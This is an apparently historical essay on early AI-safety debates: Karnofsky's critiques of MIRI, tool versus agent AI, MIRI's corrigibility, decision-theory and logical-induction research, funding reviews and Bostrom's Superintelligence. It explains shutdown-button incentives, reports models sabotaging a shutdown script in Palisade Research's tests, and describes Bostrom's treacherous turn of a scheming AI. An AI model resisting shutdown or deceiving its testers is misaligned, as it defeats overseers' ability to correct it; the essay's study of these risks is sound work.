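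Yudkowsky also denied that AI was a case of Pascal's mugging. He put the chance of disaster at more than 50%, so he didn't need to argue from a remote possibility. This doesn't settle Karnofsky's original question of whether the institute could do anything about the danger, because a donor can be sure that a danger is real and still have only a tiny chance of preventing it.

### Is a Friendly AI safe?

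Karnofsky set out his full case in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Those who commented on a draft included Beckstead, Dario Amodei, Cari Tuna and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director. Muehlhauser thought the objections were either correct, or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained.

Karnofsky first argued that a superintelligence designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked an apparently airtight argument that the institute's design was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. The safety argument might contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of safety, or the AI might have a false picture of the world. Cryptographers still make errors of this kind after decades of practice.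 By the institute's own reasoning, a small error could be fatal, and Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, had already given one reply. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he compared humanity's position to having a terminal disease. He put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he thought even a badly timed attempt at a cure was better than doing nothing. This is a good answer if someone will build a superintelligence anyway, but a weaker one if the institute's work makes people more willing to build it.

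Developers now have some of the feedback Karnofsky wanted. They test AI agents, release them, find faults and retrain them, without trying to prove that the agents are Friendly. This helps with mistakes that people can survive and correct, but his objection still applies to an agent so powerful that its first serious mistake would be irreversible.

### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. An *agent* works out which action would best achieve a goal and takes it, while a *tool* does the same calculation but only reports the answer. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought a superintelligence could work this way and could even help people solve the problem of Friendliness. Since almost all existing software could run as a tool, he thought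 people should expect future AI to do so by default.

He had sketched the idea for Tallinn as a short program. It works out what the user wants, uses a fixed set of data to predict the result of every possible action, scores the results and displays the winner. Only the prediction step needs abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

Tallinn replied that a trivial "master" program could turn this tool into an agent. For example, the program could repeatedly query the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add, and that a tool would be enormously dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to take over the world. But he thought Friendliness research would help little, because a greedy or reckless user would ignore it. Tallinn also predicted that competing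 groups would want to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for a human.

The institute's supporters replied further in 2012. Yudkowsky accepted that tools might be somewhat safer, but argued that specifying one correctly was not much easier than specifying an agent, even if it sounded safer in English. Another commenter pointed out that people might follow a long, complicated plan without understanding what it would do. A system administrator said that when he automated his own work, he first wrote a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible.

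AI companies have since followed much the same path, building language models that answered questions and then connecting them to programs that let them browse the web, write and run code, and act on the results. Tallinn was right about how easy this step would be and how strong the incentives were. Karnofsky had expected mainly reckless people to take it, but agents are useful enough that cautious companies build them too. His distinction still matters in practice, since people can require an agent to ask for approval before it does anything important. This requirement protects them only if they understand what they are approving, and they lose much of the benefit of automation if they have to check every step.

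Karnofsky also wrongly predicted how developers would build powerful AI. He told Tallinn that the best chess programs came from people writing the right algorithms, not from programs teaching themselves from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the rules by playing against itself. Modern systems mostly learn their abilities in training and lack the readable list of options and scores that Karnofsky had imagined.

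### Too specific a scenario

Karnofsky next objected that the institute's scenario required too many things to happen together. If an outcome depends on five steps, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it, its probability is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%. The institute's work mattered only if AI made a sudden jump to general intelligence, and if the idea of a Friendly goal still made sense by then. Karnofsky thought more limited AI might first change the world so much that any earlier theory became useless. He compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

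He also doubted that programmers could separate intelligence from Friendliness. They judged Siri's intelligence, for example, by how helpful it was, so good behaviour might come with building a capable system. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Amodei, who joined the 2011 call, had similar doubts. He suggested that there might be a bomb, but that it might look nothing like the one the institute was trying to defuse.

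Tallinn replied that the institute's scenario was only one of many. For example, scientists whose minds ran on computers might design a superintelligence very quickly. He argued that every such route was dangerous because nobody could reverse it. His argument broadens the case for studying AI risk but offers less support for the institute's theory.

Karnofsky's objection was about half right. Neural networks made most of the institute's early designs irrelevant, and training a model to be helpful is part of making it useful, as he expected. But capability has not guaranteed good behaviour, since models trained on human approval sometimes learn to get that approval without behaving well. Researchers still need to distinguish what a system can do from what it aims at, especially when it can act without waiting for a person.

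### A weak organisation

Karnofsky saw little reason to trust the institute to carry out its plans, even if its arguments were right. It had few publications for its size and few impressive endorsements. Its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with its main views. Its members believed that they were unusually rational but had few achievements to support this, and he thought the belief made them too quick to blame criticism on poor reasoning. They had passed up chances to test themselves, such as developing a commercial product. Somebody had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, or 22% of a year's budget.

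Muehlhauser largely agreed. He had joined as an intern in April 2011, and what he saw made him uncomfortable asking people to donate. Until that September the institute had no strategic plan and no working donor database, and it ignored its accountant's recommendations. When he became director and phoned its advisers, most told him that the institute had never asked them for advice. He listed the improvements since then, many of which came from a beginner's guide to running non-profits. Yudkowsky said that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that donations had kept it going until it found someone who could.

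One LessWrong reader worried that if the institute had ignored well-known advice about management, it might also have ignored the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. The later success of AI agents doesn't answer this criticism, since the institute didn't build them. According to Karnofsky, its staff had once thought they might realistically build a general AI themselves, well before any other group.

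Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for future grants instead of giving it to the institute. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. Yudkowsky published a reply on tool AI in June 2012, and Muehlhauser published one on the organisation in July.

### Common ground in 2014

The three men met in January 2014 and agreed on more than their earlier exchanges suggested. Karnofsky complained that people kept referring him to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which treats existential risk as the priority without addressing whether others already work on it. After rereading the paper over lunch, Yudkowsky still thought it was correct, but wished it had included a warning that charities devoted to existential risk might not be the best way to reduce it.

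Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how well anyone can foresee the distant future. Karnofsky thought people had usually improved the world by doing obvious good, not by following long-range plans. Curing disease and reducing poverty also leave more people free to notice new dangers. Yudkowsky worried that general progress would speed up the development of dangerous AI, and that making AI safe would take longer than making it powerful. Karnofsky still thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well.

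Even so, Karnofsky called existential risk a great opportunity for donors, with nowhere near enough funding. Yudkowsky asked him how much money he would need to control before he tried to do something about bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI. Karnofsky answered that it was less than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, already had.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky gave his fullest explanation in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that an important subject must have experts. Since few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views, he concluded that the experts probably had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them. His best guess was that their objections concerned the difference between tools and agents.

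Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on machine learning. His friends told him that their colleagues had little interest in the institute's questions, or feared looking foolish if they discussed them, but did not necessarily have reasons for dismissing the risk. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 changed his view the most. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was much the same as the institute's, only clearer. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted wide praise, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms he read unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico early in 2015 persuaded him that the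 strong objections he had imagined did not exist.

This was a reasonable way to update. Experts are likely to stay silent whether they have a good objection or have never considered the question, so their silence is weak evidence. A prominent book gives anyone with a good objection a reason to publish it, so silence after the book is better evidence that they don't have one. This evidence is still limited, because busy researchers may not answer a book they think is wrong, and people who attend a conference on AI risk are more likely than others to take it seriously.

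Progress in machine learning also mattered because it undermined Karnofsky's main objection. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, made it look easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, made it seem much harder to work out how a system reached its conclusions. He had known both outcomes were possible but had thought them unlikely. In 2015 he also changed his view of how soon AI might transform society, and he later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he thought AI would more likely than not be able to do all the key tasks in science and technology this century.

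Karnofsky had also come to trust some of the people making the arguments. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, particularly impressed him, and he found that staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute usually argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, not infinitesimal ones. By then he was sharing a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his views. People find it hard to judge such influences on themselves, especially when, like Karnofsky, they learned some of what they know about AI researchers' opinions from friends.

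By his own account, he changed his mind mainly because his beliefs about the experts changed. He had heard the basic arguments by 2007, and *Superintelligence* added little that was new to him. Advances in machine learning then made his alternative look less feasible, and his growing trust in effective altruists made him more willing to take their arguments seriously.

In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained Open Philanthropy's plans to make AI risk a priority. That September, he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) that his change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund the field. Open Philanthropy also made a grant to MIRI that year, although its technical advisers had reservations about MIRI's research. Karnofsky still rejected the claim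 that anyone who cared about future generations had to prefer work on AI risk to GiveWell's top charities. He thought it highly defensible for people with little time to investigate to keep giving to those charities.

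## MIRI's mathematical research agenda

Yudkowsky taught LessWrong's readers to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and to choose the action with the highest expected value. From 2013, researchers at MIRI studied how a machine could do the same, and found that neither rule was complete. Someone applying Bayes' rule has to know everything that follows logically from each hypothesis, which no real reasoner does. Someone comparing expected values has to know what would happen if she acted differently, and it is hard to say what that means for a program that can only do what is in its code. People usually get by without resolving these difficulties, but MIRI's researchers worried that a superintelligence might resolve them in ways its designers didn't intend. They called the mathematical study of such questions *agent foundations*.

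In 2013, just after selling the Singularity Summit, MIRI made technical research its main work. In December 2014 it released a research agenda by Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, and his colleague Benya Fallenstein. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each main problem.

### Theory before practice

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They doubted that testing alone could show that a system was aligned, and cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that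 picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. They argued that a superintelligence could find far stranger solutions, and that the first of these might kill its designers.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted designers to know exactly what problem an intelligent system solves, and why a particular system should be expected to solve it. They used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by listing every possible continuation and working backwards from the final positions. No computer can complete that list, but a programmer who understands the ideal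 method can explain why a shortcut approximates it. MIRI hoped to describe a similar ideal for general intelligence.

Soares and Fallenstein knew that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them. They thought people might reach superintelligence using poorly understood methods, but doubted that anyone could then align the result. The success of neural networks fits their expectations about capability and leaves open whether safety needs the theory. Their chess analogy is weaker on this point, because chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and nobody knows whether general intelligence has an equally simple ideal.

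MIRI's researchers chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment in particular. They also wanted problems that would be unsafe to leave to an AI. An AI with imperfect vision could still help improve computer vision, but an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to design a system without that incentive.

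### The problems

Standard theories of ideal reasoning treat the reasoner as standing outside the world it observes. An AI runs on hardware that it can alter and has to reason about environments that contain it. It may also describe the world differently from the people who set its goals. Suppose they ask for as much diamond as possible and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the AI's best physical theory turns out not to include atoms, it needs some way to identify diamond using that theory.

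*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Someone might have a full description of a complicated machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes and still be unable to work out which chute it will use. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows where the ball will land. Most practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty, including reasoning about what a piece of software will do.

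An AI that improves itself must also decide whether to trust a successor smarter than itself. It can't check everything the successor would do, because a successor it could fully predict would not be smarter. It might instead reason that the successor acts only on what it can prove, and that whatever the successor proves is true. But Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb showed that no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove that everything it proves is true. An AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker system than its own, but after enough generations little reasoning power would be left.

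The last problem on the agenda was to have an AI learn what people value, since nobody could write it all down. An AI might learn the wrong rule from its training examples, as Yudkowsky had warned with his example of microscopic smiling faces. Knowing its designers' intentions would not make the AI adopt them, just as people who know that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction still use contraceptives. Soares and Fallenstein suggested that an AI should identify which questions its examples leave open and ask its operators about them.

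### Corrigibility

MIRI's researchers called an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it even when it could stop them. In the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied a small version of the problem. They looked for goals that would make an AI shut down when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the button press.

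Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of value if it keeps working and none if somebody presses the button, which has a 20% chance of happening. Its expected value is 80, so disabling the button would gain it 20. If the designers award it 150 units for shutting down, it does better by provoking them into pressing the button. Armstrong's proposal, *utility indifference*, is to make up the difference exactly. The AI then gets 100 units either way:

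0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100

Under this proposal, the AI has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to make sure that any new programs it writes will obey the button, so Soares and Fallenstein called the proposal only a partial solution.

In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that an AI uncertain about its goals would welcome correction. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that such an AI would welcome evidence about what to value but would still resist changes to how it learned from that evidence, even if its method was faulty. Penalties for deception have a similar weakness, because the AI gains by finding ways to mislead people that the definition of deception does not cover. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an AI with no incentive to deceive, but did not know how to specify one.

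### Newcomb's problem

MIRI's work on decision theory began with programs that face copies of themselves. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither can influence the other, so each seems to gain $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does. But they reason identically, so both defect and get $1,000 each instead of $1,000,000. The situation is far-fetched for people, but anyone can copy a program, and other agents may predict what it will do by reading its code.

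The philosopher Robert Nozick published a similar puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Given the predictor's record, the expected values are:

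One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

An agent following *causal decision theory* judges an action only by what it causes, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If *p* is the probability that this box is full, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*, so the agent takes both. It usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor predicted this choice and left the opaque box empty.

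Evidential decision theory does worse in another standard thought experiment, in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because wanting to would suggest that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to protect her.

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) tried to get the better answer in both cases. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in more than one place. Two working calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate predictor has a model of the agent's decision function. An agent who imagines taking both boxes should therefore also imagine that the predictor's model takes both and that the opaque box is empty.

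In their notation, causal decision theory chooses the action *a* that maximises

E(V | do(act = a), x)

and functional decision theory the one that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V) is the expected value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* represents its beliefs, and *G* is a map of what depends on what. The "do" means that the agent changes one item in its picture of the world and works out what else changes. In the first formula, that item is its physical act, so the contents of the box stay fixed. In the second, it is the output of its decision function, so the prediction also changes. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. The lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist smokes.

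| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Abstains | Smokes |
| Dilemma against a copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Many philosophers think that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she pays people for what they do, however they reach the decision, and that anyone can take one box. They also imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding contracts in advance, one to take a single box and one never to smoke. The theorist would sign the first, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, but refuse the second. By the theorist's own standards, it is worth becoming a person who takes one box. An AI able to rewrite its own code could make itself take one box without a contract, so designers who gave it causal decision theory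 should not expect it to keep the theory unchanged.

The formula works only if somebody supplies *G*. Researchers can discover causes through observation and experiment, but they have no comparable method for discovering which events depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Schwarz, MacAskill and the replies

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it. His *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a man who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. A functional decision theorist refuses, since blackmailers tend to avoid people they predict won't pay. Schwarz considers this insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can't change that. One reader answered that a perfect predictor would never have blackmailed him, so the case is impossible. Schwarz replied that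 he had meant a very reliable but fallible predictor. He accepted that, on average, selfish people who follow the theory often do better than selfish people who don't, but he denied that this makes it right for someone who is being blackmailed to refuse.

Schwarz also proposed a simpler way to make an agent resist blackmail, by changing what it cares about. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather face ruin than pay, and one who cared about her copy as much as herself would cooperate with it. This is practical for AI because designers can try to choose an agent's goals as well as its decision theory. Changing its goals would not make the agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise.

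MacAskill published *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019, at Carl Shulman's suggestion. In his main example, a person must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if she expected the person to take the right-hand one. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted "right" and so had put the bomb in the left-hand box. A functional decision theorist takes the left-hand box anyway and burns to death. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the better option when a person knows exactly what each option will bring.

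Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied in the comments that we should compare policies by their expected value before the person reads the note. Always going right costs $100, while always going left costs nothing but carries a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of burning. The second policy is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing $10<sup>26</sup>. Another commenter found this unconvincing for a selfish human. If the predictor works by simulating people, a person reading the note can't be sure she isn't the simulation. But only the real person would burn, so she has a selfish reason to go right. An AI need not be selfish in this way, because its designers can give it goals that concern the whole world, regardless of which copy is acting.

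This disagreement is partly about what a decision theory is for. Demski's answer suits an engineer, who chooses how an agent will behave before knowing which situations it will meet. MacAskill accepts that it can be rational to become the kind of agent who cooperates, even if each act of cooperation is irrational. He adds that the best procedure to code into an AI would depend on the details of its world and its computing power. For example, people shouldn't build an AI that follows functional decision theory in a world where somebody punishes agents for following it.

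MacAskill's other objections are more serious for functional decision theory as a guide for engineers. A predictor could beat chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English take two, without modelling anyone's reasoning. The theory would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, although with these prizes one-boxers end up richer on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. It is also unclear when two physical systems compute the same function. If a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, it might be calculating something else or only using a different notation. Schwarz objects that imagining a function giving an output it does not give means imagining that a mathematical falsehood is true, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood.

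Demski answered that the theory was vague partly by design, as an umbrella for several related theories, and that rival theories run into similar trouble when an agent can prove things about its own behaviour. This reply explains why MIRI studied the problem but doesn't solve it. Some academic interest has followed. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein published a related defence in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both boxes but calls functional decision theory an "interesting alternative".

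### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor published it in "Logical Induction" in September 2016. They imagine a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Each day a theorem prover outputs more proofs, and traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a reasonably fast computer program that chooses its trades based on the prices.

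The prices are good if no such trader can exploit them by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose a claim costs 50 cents and its negation 40 cents. A trader who buys one share of each pays 90 cents and is certain to get $1 back. If this mispricing recurred every day, she could earn 10 cents a day forever. Other traders profit from patterns. Suppose a tenth of some very distant digits of π are 7s and nobody can find any other pattern in them, but the market price of the claim that any given one is a 7 is 20 cents. A trader who sells 1,000 of these shares takes in $200 and eventually pays out about $100. Prices that nobody can exploit must settle at about 10 cents.

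Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer can calculate such prices. Their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their trades into a single fund. It then looks for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, however the claims turn out. If the fund would buy a claim, the algorithm raises the claim's price until the fund would no longer buy it or the price reaches $1, where a buyer can't profit. Each price affects the demand for other claims, so the researchers used a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable set of prices always exists.

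Garrabrant and his colleagues derived many other properties from this criterion. The market's prices converge over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the market comes to price each one highly at about the time it appears on the list, even if its proof would take far longer to find. The market also comes to trust its own future prices, which bears on the agenda's question about trusting a successor. The criterion resembles an older argument for the laws of probability, which holds that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. That argument requires a reasoner whom nobody can ever exploit, while the criterion requires only that no fast program can exploit the market without limit, which a real computer can achieve.

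The algorithm is useless in practice because it has to simulate ever more traders and search by brute force through possible prices for many claims at once, which would take far too long on any computer. Its guarantees also concern only the long run, so the market would still meet the criterion if its prices on the first billion days were replaced with nonsense. The result doesn't settle what an agent should do, because knowing the probability that a claim is true isn't enough to work out what would happen if the agent's decision function gave a different output. Like Shannon's complete list of chess moves, the result defines an ideal that a practical system might approximate, but nobody has shown how to get from the ideal to such a system.

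### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016, while that paper was still unfinished, Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, assessed the quality of MIRI's research by examining five recent results that MIRI had picked as noteworthy. Nick Beckstead led the investigation. The reviewers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who advised the foundation on AI, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a member of the foundation's staff, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

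The reviewers generally found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on computer-checked proofs, and disagreed about one by Vanessa Kosoy. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for safety. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

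The work selected for review did not represent MIRI's whole record, because Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped with. Logical induction was one of the five, but MIRI hadn't yet written it up, so no outside academic reviewed it. MIRI also predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much longer to discuss the work. That may have been true, but MIRI expected the same reaction whether or not it had made progress, so the reaction was weaker evidence than it looked. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. He may have understood it better, or sympathy for MIRI's approach may have drawn him to the subject.

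Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but decided on $500,000 for one year. It made the grant despite "strong reservations", partly because few people were qualified to judge the research and other funders were unlikely to support it if it was better than it looked. It also credited MIRI with helping other researchers into the field and with describing in depth, as early as 2001, the problem of giving an AI the right values, when hardly anyone else did. Part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. But Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more reluctant to work on AI risk.

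These reasons concerned people and ideas more than theorems. Open Philanthropy also listed MIRI's commitment to effective altruism in its favour, which an ordinary science funder would not have done. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant so far. By then it was trying to address one of the reviewers' main criticisms. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes a second agenda, based on machine learning, that was to take up about half of its research time.

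The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Most of its advisers still doubted the research, but it now thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that the work would prove extremely valuable. One enthusiastic expert is modest evidence after so many lukewarm reviews, though he was judging MIRI's strongest result, which the academics had not seen. The decision also depended on the size of the possible benefit, a kind of argument Karnofsky had distrusted in 2010.

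### From secrecy to public warning

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It feared that progress on understanding AI might help others build powerful systems sooner, and it wanted its staff to explore ideas without having to consider whether each was safe to publish. Some work on agent foundations continued in public. Under the policy, outsiders could no longer judge most of MIRI's work, but its funding continued. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, and a further $7.7 million over two years followed in 2020.

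In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the private research its leaders had begun in 2017 and had been most excited about. They were now looking for more promising approaches. Secrecy makes it hard to tell why the work failed. The problems may have been too difficult, or the approach may have been wrong. Outside criticism might have shown which, but MIRI had given that up by keeping the research private.

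MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication in 2023 and explained the new strategy in January 2024. It called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better. Its agent foundations team left later in 2024. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that any superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. They still held the premise of the 2014 agenda, that people must understand a smarter-than-human AI before they build one, but they campaigned to delay its development because they no longer expected the theory to be ready in time.

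### What alignment researchers still use

Other researchers took up MIRI's questions more readily than its mathematics. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind paper, cites Soares and Fallenstein's agenda as one source of its problem definitions, but proposes to solve the problems by training systems on human feedback. Shane Legg, one of its co-authors, had told Yudkowsky ten years earlier that nobody could solve Friendliness without a concrete design to work on. MIRI saw a fair amount of overlap between its two agendas and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Steinhardt and others.

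Corrigibility has lasted best of MIRI's research topics, because researchers can now test it. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models simple mathematical problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish, in some cases despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. This resembles the behaviour that Soares and Fallenstein predicted, but it does not show that the models value their own survival. Training had rewarded them for completing tasks, and the instructions may have seemed to conflict. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has continued the theoretical work, proposing to train agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and later, so that they won't give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown.

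Newcomb's problem has also become a test for language models, which often interact with copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies whether models cooperate more when they learn that they are similar. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, including the dilemma between exact copies. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. A model that cooperates because its partner is similar may be following the reasoning in functional decision theory or repeating arguments from its training data.

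Kosoy, whose paper had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers, went on to develop *infra-Bayesianism* with Alexander Appel. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of the single one an ordinary Bayesian uses, and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. This helps when the environment is too complicated for the agent to represent, as it must be if it contains the agent itself or someone predicting its actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and gives Newcomb's problem as an example of a situation that both causal and evidential decision theory misrepresent.

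## The Puerto Rico conference and the move into machine learning

At the start of 2014, perhaps a few hundred people worried seriously about superintelligence, and few of them built AI systems. By the end of 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, had run joint experiments on training a machine to do what people want. A book by Bostrom, a conference in Puerto Rico and about $7 million in grants helped bring this about. Some of the same people had helped start the two companies.

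### Superintelligence

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He expressed the speed of an intelligence explosion as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. Bostrom had no measurements to show which of these would happen, just as Yudkowsky had none for his analogy with a nuclear chain reaction.

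The first system to pull far ahead might be able to impose its goals on everyone else. Bostrom thought those goals could be almost anything. He also argued that almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources, which he called *instrumental convergence*. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips turns the whole Earth, including its people, into paperclips.

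Testing might not expose the danger, because an AI with bad goals would do best to behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this a *treacherous turn*. By Bayes' rule, if an AI with good goals and a scheming one are equally likely to pass a test, a pass doesn't change the odds of having one rather than the other. But this argument assumes that the AI schemes competently from the start. A less competent one would sometimes reveal its goals, and its developers could learn from that.

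Yudkowsky had made many of these arguments by 2008, and Bostrom discussed Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition at length. Bostrom organised the material better and had the standing of an Oxford professor writing for a university press. His readers were also more powerful than Yudkowsky's. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also recommended it. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

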